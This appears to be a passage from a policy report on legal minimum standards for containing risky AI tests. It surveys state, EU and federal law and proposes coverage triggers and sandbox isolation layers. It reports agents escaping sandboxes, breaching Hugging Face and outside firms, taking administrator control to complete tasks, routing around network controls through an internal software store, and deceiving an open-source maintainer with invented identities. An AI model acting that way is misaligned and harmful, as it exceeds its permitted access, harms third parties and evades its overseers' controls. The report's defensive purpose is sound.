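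The behaviour must have occurred **outside an evaluation designed to elicit it**. The breach happened during an evaluation, but ExploitGym was meant to measure whether agents could exploit assigned software. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met, because nobody designed the test to produce an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that the breach was the kind of behaviour it had tried to elicit, since it had asked for the greatest hacking ability its models could show. That reply seems weak, but the statutes don't specify how closely the behaviour must match the test's design.

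**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase the damage it could do, and a breach with limited financial harm and no injuries is far less severe than a catastrophe as the statute defines it.

The definition of catastrophic risk lists certain kinds of conduct, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". OpenAI's agents did both. But the definition also requires that the conduct could foreseeably lead to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a lawyer could dispute whether this breach showed that it could.

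OpenAI could therefore have concluded in good faith that it owed California no report. The same wording fits the other incidents even less well. Anthropic's models ran on machines that were already online by mistake, so they had no barrier to defeat to reach the internet. The agent in AISI's test deceived the maintainers of an open-source project, not "the frontier developer".

A duty to report might not have achieved much in OpenAI's case anyway. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) allows 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July and announced it the next day, well inside both limits. The report also only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved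 internal use. It goes to a state agency, and the reporting provisions don't require anyone to tell the company under attack.

Reporting deadlines that start at discovery also do nothing to speed up discovery. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August, so a deadline would not have started for about seven months. Reporting rules depend on developers monitoring their tests, which these laws don't require.

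### The European Union

The EU's AI Act mostly excludes testing before release. Under Article 2(8), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they go on the market or into service. Such work must still comply with other EU law.

The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. An exercise in a simulated network probably doesn't become a real-world test just because someone left a connection open, but AISI's deliberate use of the live internet shows that the boundary isn't clear. According to the Act's explanatory recitals, the exclusion also doesn't excuse a company from its duties once the product of its research reaches the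 market.

Lawyers can disagree about whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act counts supply "for own use" as putting a system into service, so it may cover a model that a company uses in its own business. The argument for covering a test run before any such use is weaker. On this reading, the exclusion would probably have covered OpenAI's research prototype. It applies less clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market when it ran the test.

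Once the Act applies, Article 55(1) requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure (CSET, 2025). The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks covers those that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. This is the best textual argument that the Act governs dangerous tests, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), and no regulator has yet turned it into a specific rule about containment.

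The Act leaves the detail to a voluntary code, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which includes a Safety and Security chapter. Regulators will presume that a company that signs and follows the Code complies with the Act. CSET reported in July 2025 that OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic supported the Code and that Meta would not sign.

Several commitments apply before release. According to a summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories run lighter evaluations at set points in a model's life, which can include changes in what the model can access or use. They also continue development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. A careful signatory could read this as a reason to pause and reconsider before giving an agent internet access. However, each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as an American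 developer writes its own framework.

The chapter's security provisions come closest to requiring a sandbox. They protect unreleased models and treat a model that copies itself out as a kind of insider threat, with sandboxes among the defences. These provisions are valuable, but they address a different danger from the one in OpenAI's July 2026 test, where the models stayed in place but their commands reached other people's computers. A developer could secure its model weights well and still run a test like that.

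The Code's reporting rules are considerably better than those in the state laws. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the Code's "serious incidents" include major cybersecurity breaches as well as deaths and severe harm to health. It would be much easier to argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Code, unless the exclusion for testing removed the duty to report altogether. The Commission gained enforcement powers over these models only on 2 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI started shutting down its tests.

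### Bills in Congress

**The FRONTIER Act** (H.R. 9925) is the broadest of the federal bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's requirements as model documentation, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. Whether the bill covers a company depends on how much the company spends on AI research and development.

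The bill would apply nationally much of what California, New York and Illinois already require. It might go further on testing, because its evaluations cover a model's whole life, including training. But Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, has acknowledged that it leaves containment largely implicit. Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported in August that he said the bill assumes "a lot on containment" and that he wanted to add "explicit containment prescription guidelines". He was also asking for advice on how to write containment into law without relying on companies to volunteer.

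If Subramanyam succeeds, the FRONTIER Act could become the first federal minimum standard of the kind this report describes. Depending on the wording, the "guidelines" might still be advice that testers don't have to follow. The bill's sponsors also want one national standard to replace differing state laws. If that standard displaced state rules and left out containment, states could no longer require containment themselves.

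Subramanyam hoped a committee would meet in September to amend the bill. As of 9 September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action since the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced.

**The AI Kill Switch Act** deals with models that are already dangerous. Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), companies would have to build the means to shut down, slow or suspend their models. The Homeland Security secretary could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

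The bill would apply to companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models developed with at least $100 million worth of computing. Penalties could reach $20 million a day. Its triggers are ten deaths, $100 million in damage, an attempt by a model to conceal its abilities or evade shutdown, and a loss of control. These thresholds are much lower than the states' definition of an incident. The Hugging Face breach might well have qualified as a loss of control, without anyone having to prove deception.

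A kill switch would have made little difference in July, though, because OpenAI and AISI could both stop their agents but noticed too late that they needed to. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes a provision that may be more useful for testing, which would require companies to preserve forensic records of incidents. Moran had introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in June.

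Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act** in September 2025. It would require developers to give the Department of Energy detailed information about a model, including its weights, design and training data, before deploying it. The department would evaluate the most advanced systems and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days.

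MIRI, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, praises the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) but objects that it requires no disclosure before training or internal use. This is the bill's main weakness for governing risky tests, because a company could run every dangerous test before it had to tell the department anything. The department would itself test for loss of control and weapons potential, so it too would need somewhere safe to run its evaluations.

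Congress appears not to have enacted any of these bills by early December 2026. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that comes closer than any of them to setting mandatory minimum safeguards. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology would set standards that address agents "escaping secure testing environments", and independent auditors would check compliance. But the framework has no legislative text, and Cantwell had no part in the separate bill that the Senate's Republican leader was preparing.

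In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He would also make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside a company could see whether it contained its tests properly, but they would need a standard for judging the company's containment.

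David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes an industry shaping rules to suit itself, often because large firms can afford requirements that would put smaller rivals out of business. Anthropic has an obvious interest, and a drafter should take the objection seriously when deciding what small evaluators must pay for. The objection is weaker against a basic rule, such as checking that a machine is offline, because following it costs a small firm little.

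### Computer misuse law and negligence

General law still applies to AI tests. SB 53 states that its duties do not "relieve any party from any duties or obligations imposed under other law", and New York's Act contains nearly the same words. If an agent enters a company's systems during a test, the company might therefore invoke hacking law or sue for negligence.

The main American computer misuse statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that a person act "with intent to secure access to any program or data" and know that the access is unauthorised. Both statutes fit what the agents did at Hugging Face, but it is difficult to find a person who had the necessary intent.

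A model is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to charge the company or someone who works there. OpenAI's staff intended their agents to attack the software in ExploitGym. They did not order an attack on Hugging Face, and their attempt to keep the agents offline is evidence that they didn't want one. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that their machines had no connection to the outside world. AISI did open the connection, but its purpose was to let agents download tools.

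The agents' written reasoning doesn't obviously solve this. Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was out of scope, and a human employee who wrote the same thing would have given prosecutors strong evidence. A company can be liable for what its employees intend, but no settled rule treats a model's reasoning as the company's state of mind. The word "agent" is misleading here, since in law it normally means a person who acts for someone else.

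Recklessness is a more promising argument because OpenAI resumed testing after several warnings. But where the American statute mentions recklessness, it applies to the damage, and the prosecutor must still prove that the access was intentional. Under the British Act, recklessness about impairing a computer can be enough, but the accused must still have known that the act was unauthorised. The case would look much stronger if staff had learned that agents were inside Hugging Face and let them continue.

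This gives testers a reason not to watch closely, because what they learn may make a prosecution possible, and a tester who doesn't watch can more easily claim ignorance. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but that usually requires proof that someone suspected the truth and avoided confirming it. A legal duty to monitor would remove much of the advantage of not looking.

The American statute also lets victims sue, typically if their losses reach $5,000 within a year. They must still prove a violation, including intent. The same provision bars claims for the "negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware", and a developer would probably cite that bar if sued over a badly built test.

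**Negligence** does not require proof of intent. A claimant has to show that the tester owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Hugging Face could cite the internet access that agents gained in May, the alert in June and the crash on 4 July as evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen trouble. The companies that Anthropic's models attacked could argue that a reasonable tester checks whether its machines are online.

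Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or whether someone else shares the blame. New York's RAISE Act expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible. When a test involves a developer, an evaluator and a software supplier, that argument could take years to resolve.

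Another obstacle is that courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, where nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Much of the cost of an intrusion is purely financial, including staff time, outside investigators and replacing stolen credentials. An open-source maintainer who spent an evening arguing with AISI's agent would have even less to claim.

Negligence law also lacks an agreed standard for these tests. A court would have to decide what a reasonable tester does, relying on expert witnesses and industry practice at the time, which in July 2026 was not very good. A statutory minimum would give courts a firmer standard, since in many American states breach of a safety statute can help to prove negligence, or even settle whether the defendant was careless. A regulator could also require the safeguard before any harm occurs, whereas a lawsuit comes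 afterward.

### The gaps a floor would fill

| Gap | What the law does now | What a floor would add |
|---|---|---|
| **Isolation during tests** | State laws enforce whatever a developer has promised. The EU Code mentions sandboxes mainly to stop a model from copying itself out. | A required level of isolation, whatever the developer's policy |
| **Live monitoring** | State frameworks must address models that evade oversight, but need not provide for anyone to watch a run. | Someone or something watching, with the power to stop the run |
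| **Logs of each run** | Developers must keep certain documents. The Kill Switch Act would preserve records after an incident. | Complete records of every covered test, kept from the start |
| **Models that never reach the public** | State frameworks can apply, but transparency reports do not. The EU Act largely excludes testing before release. | Duties that begin with the test |
| **External evaluators** | The state laws bind those who train frontier models. | Duties for whoever runs the test |
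| **Harm below the catastrophic level** | State reporting mostly requires death, injury or $1 billion in damage. The EU Code is broader. | Protection for third parties against ordinary intrusions |
| **Telling the victim** | State incident reports go to government agencies. | Prompt notice to the affected third party |
| **A standard of care** | Courts would have to work out what a reasonable tester does, after the harm. | A minimum that testers know in advance |

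## Deciding which tests the floor covers

A legislature could limit the floor to tests with "a high likelihood of harming third parties". This would exempt harmless puzzles, but it would probably also have exempted most of the tests that went wrong in 2026. The wording doesn't specify whether likelihood refers to one run or a whole series, how serious the harm must be, or whether the tester's own precautions count. Depending on those choices, the same test can look almost perfectly safe or almost certain to hurt someone.

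### One run or many

Anthropic's first search of its records found six runs out of 141,006 that had broken into outside organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, which nobody would ordinarily call a high likelihood.

But developers repeat tests many thousands of times. Suppose every run has the same probability *p* of harming someone, regardless of what happens in the other runs. The chance that *n* runs are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.0000426, that chance is about 35% over 10,000 runs and reaches 50% after about 16,300.

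AISI's rate was far higher, with agents going beyond the limits of the test in ten of its 122 runs, or 8%. At that rate, a set of nine runs would more likely than not include at least one such run. The rate also varied widely between models, as shown in this table of the chance of at least one bad run.

| Observed rate | One run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first count (6 in 141,006) | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 35% |
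| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol (1 in 35) | 3% | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| AISI, all models (10 in 122) | 8% | 57% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 (9 in 43) | 21% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Anthropic counted break-ins, while AISI counted any action outside the test's limits, including failed attempts. Anthropic's total also includes many exercises that caused no trouble, so the rate in the few faulty ones must have been higher than the overall 0.004%.

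The assumption that runs are independent is also wrong, because four of Anthropic's six runs came from a single exercise and hit the same organisation. Counting three incidents instead of six runs lowers the chance of at least one incident in 10,000 runs from 35% to 19%.

At a given average rate of harm, clustering makes a first incident less likely but makes further incidents much more likely once the first has happened. Suppose a developer has 100 exercises and runs each of them 100 times. Harm is possible only in a faulty exercise, where one run in ten harms someone. For the average to match Anthropic's rate, about one exercise in 2,350 must be faulty. The developer then has only a 4% chance of harming anyone, but if one of its exercises is faulty, it should expect about ten harmful runs.

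Agents can also create the connection themselves. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after sharing messages, which could be counted as 700 harmful runs or as one attack. At AISI, later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left. The formula doesn't apply to tests like these, because one agent's success changes the odds for the rest.

Small samples cause a different problem. The other five models in AISI's test took no unsanctioned actions in 44 combined runs, but if their true rate were 6.6%, AISI would still see that result about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that a model's rate is below Anthropic's 0.004%, a tester would need about 70,000 runs without an unsanctioned action. The tester needs to know whether the floor applies before the first run, when it can't yet have that evidence.

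### How much harm counts

Some proposals cover only disasters. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft in which Anthropic set the threshold for blocking a model at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That threshold may be sensible for blocking a model, but it would be far too high for requiring basic precautions in testing, since none of the 2026 incidents came near it.

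Counting every contact with an outsider would make the floor too broad. It would cover tests in which an agent only downloads a free program from someone else's computer, and people generally don't object to that.

It is better to define harm by what the agent does, without setting a minimum financial loss, because the size of the damage depends partly on luck. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published seems to have run only on security vendors' systems, but it could have reached a hospital. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) called the data reported stolen in OpenAI's case fairly benign but added that more sensitive targets were easy to imagine.

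The definition also affects the rates. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, but none caused real-world harm, so its rate would be zero under a law that counted only completed harm. Near misses would also go uncounted. Porcaro mentions another AISI test, in which a model given an impossible task tried to breach the institute's own systems to find answers. The attempt hurt no third party, but it was a useful warning about what agents do with such tasks.

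### Before or after safeguards

Each of these testers could honestly have said that the risk was low with its safeguards in place, because each trusted a precaution that turned out not to work.

If coverage depends on how likely harm is after safeguards, testers can exempt themselves by trusting the same precautions that the floor is meant to check. A tester that planned excellent protections would fall outside the law and could then legally drop them.

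Regulators have good reasons to look at residual risk, the risk that remains after precautions. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects the Act's rules for high-risk systems to a principle from safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company must keep reducing a risk until any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Regulators can use it to judge whether a covered company has done enough, but the law must first decide who is covered. Teichmann also points out that the Act sets no numerical limit for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, so drafters can't borrow one from it.

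American tort law uses residual risk to decide who pays for accidents. For activities classed as "ultrahazardous" or "abnormally dangerous", such as blasting, a company can owe compensation even if it was careful, partly because care cannot remove the danger. Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs in this class. Even if courts agreed, they would be deciding who pays for accidents, and the law would still need a separate rule for who must take precautions.

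Testers should be least willing to count the model's own good behaviour as a safeguard. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's July incident in a simulation with no internet access. They edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the software maintainer it was about to attack was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even after 16 such edits, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

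Mythos 5 was not the only model to do this. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The simulation can't establish how often this would happen in a real test, but it does show that a model's good answers to questions about right and wrong are not enough to conclude that a test is safe.

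*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". That supports judging a test's danger as if its safeguards might fail.

### What "high likelihood" would mean in court

Courts don't attach a fixed percentage to "likely". In *Re H*, a British child-protection case from 1995, the House of Lords took the word to mean a real possibility that nobody could sensibly ignore, given the gravity of the feared harm. A court that read the floor this way might well count a 35% chance, or a much smaller one, as "likely".

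However, "high likelihood" is stronger than "likely", and a tester's lawyer would argue that it means more than 50%. On that reading, the floor would not cover 10,000 runs at Anthropic's rate, which would have a 35% chance of causing harm. The lawyer could also divide the series into 100 batches of 100 runs, each with a 0.4% chance of causing harm, though the total risk would be the same.

A drafter who wants to keep the phrase should therefore define it as a minimum probability that a tester's planned runs, taken together, would lead to any unauthorised access if no safeguards were in place. With a threshold of 1%, for example, the floor would cover a series of about 240 runs at Anthropic's rate. But the tester would still have to estimate that rate in advance, and in 2026 nobody knew the rates until after the incidents.

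"High likelihood" is therefore a poor criterion for coverage. The legislature should itself decide which kinds of test are dangerous enough to cover, and describe them by features that a tester can check beforehand. Estimates of likelihood could still help a regulator revise that description as evidence accumulates.

### Five possible triggers

The simplest feature to check is the **size of the developer or the computing power** used to train the model. The American state laws already use both. But a rule aimed at large developers misses small evaluators and small companies that adapt someone else's powerful model. It also covers everything a large developer does, including the letter-shifting puzzle Dynastic. A developer could avoid the rule by moving its riskiest tests to a contractor.

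A computing threshold that applies to a model no matter who tests it would close that gap, but it would still be a rough guide. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* notes a correlation between training computing and capability, but warns that relying on it "could miss other systems that may pose risk".

**Measured capability** is closer to the danger. The law could, for example, cover any model that has reached a certain score in hacking. But someone has to run the dangerous test to get the score, so the rule wouldn't cover a new model's first test, when its testers know least about it. OpenAI's research prototype was in this position.

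A high threshold would also miss models that do damage without much skill. According to Anthropic, the models in its first three incidents used basic techniques and exploited no complex vulnerabilities. But the trigger would apply to a strong model even when it had no tools and only answered questions.

A developer could keep scores low by testing half-heartedly, or could delay measuring. The model may also distort the result, especially if the law is based on how often it misbehaves. Claude Opus 5.5 made no attacks in the recreated incident, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was in an alignment test. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust its results.

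A list of **dangerous subjects**, such as hacking, biological weapons and self-improvement, is easy to understand and matches the categories in many company policies. It would have covered all the tests that led to the main incidents of 2026. But it would also cover a multiple-choice biology exam, and a tester could get around it by renaming a hacking exercise "software engineering".

A more serious objection comes from an incident in OpenAI's records. On 8 May, an agent in training attacked the company's software store while trying to get around limits on its network access. It had only been asked to complete a spreadsheet, a task nobody would have put on a list of dangerous subjects.

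OpenAI found other cases like this. In one, an agent had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took full administrator control of its environment and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it for succeeding. The subject of these tasks had little to do with the behavior, which arose when the agent couldn't reach its goal with the tools it had been given.

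That points towards the **configuration of the test**: which tools the model has, which systems it can reach and which safeguards the tester has removed. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), Australian government guidance from November, takes roughly this approach. It focuses on "higher-risk testing", in which a model has access to code execution, tools, credentials or networks, or testers have reduced its safeguards.

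The guidance is a good starting point for a drafter, but its scope needs two changes. It is about cybersecurity, so a statute that copied its scope would leave out the spreadsheet. It also requires only one feature for a test to be covered, so it could include an agent whose only tool is a calculator.

The details of a configuration rule matter. If it applied only to tests with internet access, Anthropic and Irregular would have thought their exercises were exempt. Open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber testing in July but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), so the rule would also cover fewer tests over time. If it applied to tests with "reduced" safeguards, developers whose public models have the weakest safeguards would have the least to reduce, and so the fewest duties. A tester might also leave a nominal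 filter on to avoid the rule.

Configuration rules can also cover too many tests. For example, a travel company that tries out a booking assistant gives a model tools and internet access, but the company is using a public product with the developer's filters in place.

The last option is a **presumption of coverage**, under which the floor applies unless the tester proves that it shouldn't. Its main advantage is that the tester has to produce the evidence. In most disputes about coverage, only the tester knows how it built the environment, so a regulator that had to prove the danger would start with almost no evidence.

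A presumption still needs another trigger to determine which tests it applies to, so it can miss any test that trigger misses. It also creates paperwork for harmless tests, which would burden universities and small companies most. Testers might submit the same standard form for every test. The law can discourage this by specifying what counts as proof and withdrawing the exemption if the proof turns out to be wrong.

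Combining configuration with a presumption seems the best of these options, because it depends on facts that exist before the test begins and places the burden of uncertainty on the party best able to reduce it.

### Should the floor reach training?

A training run is much larger than the test runs discussed so far. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a huge number of tasks, and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. Each attempt resembles a test run, with an agent, a task and often a set of tools.

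The evidence for covering these attempts is fairly strong. On 13 May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, an agent with internet access in an OpenAI training experiment used a Hugging Face credential that someone had already exposed online while it was looking for a missing protein database file. On 26 May, agents in another research workload used similar credentials to create material on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but agents were using outsiders' accounts well before the test that made the news.

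Training can also reinforce the behaviour, as OpenAI found with its research prototype. If the floor applied only once formal testing began, the model would already have engaged in the behaviour during training.

Others hold similar views about timing. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself", although AISI says it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

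The main argument against covering training is its scale. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of recorded attempts from training and testing, and no team of people could watch that many live. OpenAI also says it is hard at this scale to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. A floor that required a person to approve each task would halt training.

The scale of training is another reason to include it. At Anthropic's rate of 0.004%, a million attempts would produce about 43 harmful ones. That rate comes from hacking exercises and may be far too high for office work, but even a rate a hundred times lower would matter to a developer that trains models continuously.

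The floor should therefore cover training in which the model can use tools, and software should be able to carry out most of the duties this adds. OpenAI is already extending its automated monitoring to reinforcement learning, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The floor can exclude pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, because the model takes no actions during it.

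### Four hypothetical cases

Suppose all four cases below involve a large developer's newest model with its filters switched off. A small contractor runs the offline exercise. In the training run, the model uses a command line to complete office tasks.

| Trigger | Cyber exercise with internet access | Offline cyber exercise at a contractor | Training run on office tasks | Biology questionnaire, no tools |
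|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer size or computing power** | Covered | Missed if the rule looks at the contractor's size; covered if it follows the model | Covered | Covered needlessly |
| **Measured capability** | Covered only if someone has already measured the model | Covered only if someone has already measured the model | Probably missed, since most measurements come later | Covered needlessly once the model has a high score |
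| **Subject** | Covered | Covered | Missed | Covered needlessly |
| **Configuration** | Covered | Covered if removing filters is enough; missed if the rule requires internet access | Covered | Not covered if the rule requires tools |
| **Presumption, applied to models with tools** | Covered, and very hard to rebut | Covered; being offline is not a way out | Covered unless the tester shows that the model could not harm anyone | Not covered |

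The offline exercise is the hardest case. Disconnecting the machines is one of the floor's requirements, so a contractor that has done so should still have to meet the others, even if the added burden seems unfair. Anthropic's incidents also began with exercises that everyone involved would have classified as offline.

The floor leaves out the biology questionnaire because a sandbox would add little when the model can only write text for the people running the test. The model's answers could still help someone make a weapon, which is a reason to keep them confidential.

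### A sample definition

The following draft combines configuration with a presumption.

> **1.** A run is a covered test if the model can execute code or use other tools that act on a computer system, and either:
>
> (a) the run has no filter that the tester has shown to block harmful actions by that model; or
>
> (b) the task directs the model to attack a computer system, and the model can reach any system outside its sandbox, directly or through another service.
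>
> **2.** "Run" means one attempt by a model at a task, whether in an evaluation or in training.
>
> **3.** Clause 1 applies to the test as it is run, whatever the tester intended or believed.
>
> **4.** Runs that share an exercise, or a service through which one run can affect another, form a single test. If one of them is covered, all of them are.
>
> **5.** A run is not a covered test if, before the run begins, the tester shows that the model could not harm a third party even with an open internet connection and no filters. The tester may not rely on the model's instructions or on its training to behave well.
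>
> **6.** An exemption under clause 5 ends when the tester changes the model or its tools.
>
> **7.** A model harms a third party if, without permission, it enters that party's systems or accounts, copies or changes their data, or exposes them to malicious code, or if it deceives them to complete its task.

Clause 1 applies only to tests that give the model tools, so it excludes the biology questionnaire. Part (a) covers reduced-safeguard tests and most training. It requires a filter that works on the particular model, so a tester can't rely on a filter that exists only in name or on one built for a weaker model. Part (b) covers hacking exercises that keep their filters on but leave a way out of the test environment. It mentions "another service" because OpenAI's agents reached the internet through one.

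Part (a) makes an exception to the principle of judging a test's danger before considering its safeguards, because a proven filter can exempt a test from the floor. Without this exception, the floor would cover every test the travel company ran on its booking assistant.

**Clause 2** adds training but leaves out the everyday work that a developer's staff do with unreleased models. A drafter following Toh's argument might want to cover that work too, since it raises similar risks. But it is neither a test nor training, and separate rules would probably suit it better.

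**Clause 3** deals with Anthropic's mistake by covering a test even when the tester wrongly believes its machines are offline. This gives testers a strong reason to check. The rule is strict, and the penalties should probably distinguish careful testers from careless ones.

**Clause 4** stops a tester from dividing 10,000 runs into small batches and assessing each batch separately. It could also cover much of a company's research if everything depends on one shared software store. The company can avoid that by giving risky tests a separate store, which would also have made the events at OpenAI less likely.

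Clause 5 contains the presumption, which a tester can realistically rebut in two ways. It can show that the tools are too limited, as with a simulated office program that has only a few fixed functions, or it can use results from earlier, fully covered tests to show that the model is too weak. Measured capability is more useful for rebutting the presumption than for triggering coverage, because a model with no results is still covered by the floor. A regulator could also publish a list of models it accepts as too weak, so that a student using a small model wouldn't have to prove anything.

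**Clause 6** responds to AISI's experience, in which a judgement about internet access stayed in place after the models it was based on had been replaced. Testers will find the clause inconvenient because developers update models often, but this affects only tests that claimed an exemption, and a covered test can still go ahead. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident, and about two months later its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume under tighter controls.

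Clause 7 sets no minimum amount of damage. It would cover the agent that invented identities to pressure an open-source maintainer, even though the maintainer refused the code, and the use of an exposed Hugging Face credential in May. It wouldn't cover an agent that downloads a public file. The hardest word to apply is probably "deceives", because an agent that signs up for a website under a made-up name has arguably deceived the site's owner. A regulator could deal with small cases like that in guidance. Removing the word would be unwise, since deceiving strangers was the most alarming thing AISI's agent did.

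## Isolation requirements: sandboxes and disconnection

For covered tests, the mandatory minimum has to specify how firmly the tester must isolate the agent, and one barrier is not enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's cyber tests had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, nothing else kept the agents off the internet.

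### Layers of isolation

The innermost layer separates the agent's code from the machine that runs it. The lightest-weight option is a container, which keeps programs apart but shares the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, with other containers. Code that takes over the kernel controls the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the agent must get past another barrier to reach the host. For most tests at its strict level, METR uses either a small virtual machine or gVisor, a program that handles the agent's requests in place of the real kernel.

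AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* shows why a container alone provides weak isolation. AISI built 18 escape exercises and put each container inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escaped the container would still have no path to real systems. Models told to escape often succeeded when the container had a common configuration mistake. During development, one model got out by a path AISI hadn't intended. Every escape used a publicly known flaw. No model solved the hardest exercises, which AISI estimated would take an experienced professional one to two hours. Those results predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws, so a drafter shouldn't assume the same limits still apply.

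Separation from the host limits the damage when an agent attacks its own machine, but it doesn't help if the tester has left a connection open, as AISI did.

Network limits enforced by the sandbox control which addresses the agent's programs can contact. They can stop an agent that strays from its target, for example because it confuses an invented company with a real one. But an agent that takes control of the sandbox may be able to change those limits.

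The next layer therefore enforces network limits from outside. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes virtual machines whose network rules are enforced this way, so code inside cannot loosen them. OpenAI now uses two independent sets of controls for high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one around the cluster of machines that the sandboxes share.

An episode on 9 July shows that outside limits can block an agent's direct route to the internet but still leave it another way out. One of OpenAI's agents took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls refused the connection, but the agent then got out through Artifactory, an internal software store that the controls allowed it to contact.

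A second set of limits helps only if it can fail separately from the first. If staff generate both from the same settings file, one mistake can create a gap in both. The agent must also be unable to change the limits itself. On 19 July, agents that had taken over part of OpenAI's cloud environment created new connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the public internet. OpenAI has since added controls meant to prevent this.

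Physical separation removes the network link, which protects against unknown flaws in the software that enforces the network rules. No one can rule out such flaws. However, someone still has to carry test files in and results out. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably reached machines without an internet connection on removable drives.

Physical separation is also difficult because the model usually runs outside the sandbox, in the developer's data centre. An external evaluator normally contacts the model over the internet, so the evaluator can't fully air-gap a test unless the developer hosts it or hands over the model's weights, which developers guard closely. Anthropic handles this by permitting one outside connection, to the model's API (the interface software uses to send requests to the model), and keeping the access keys outside the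 sandbox.

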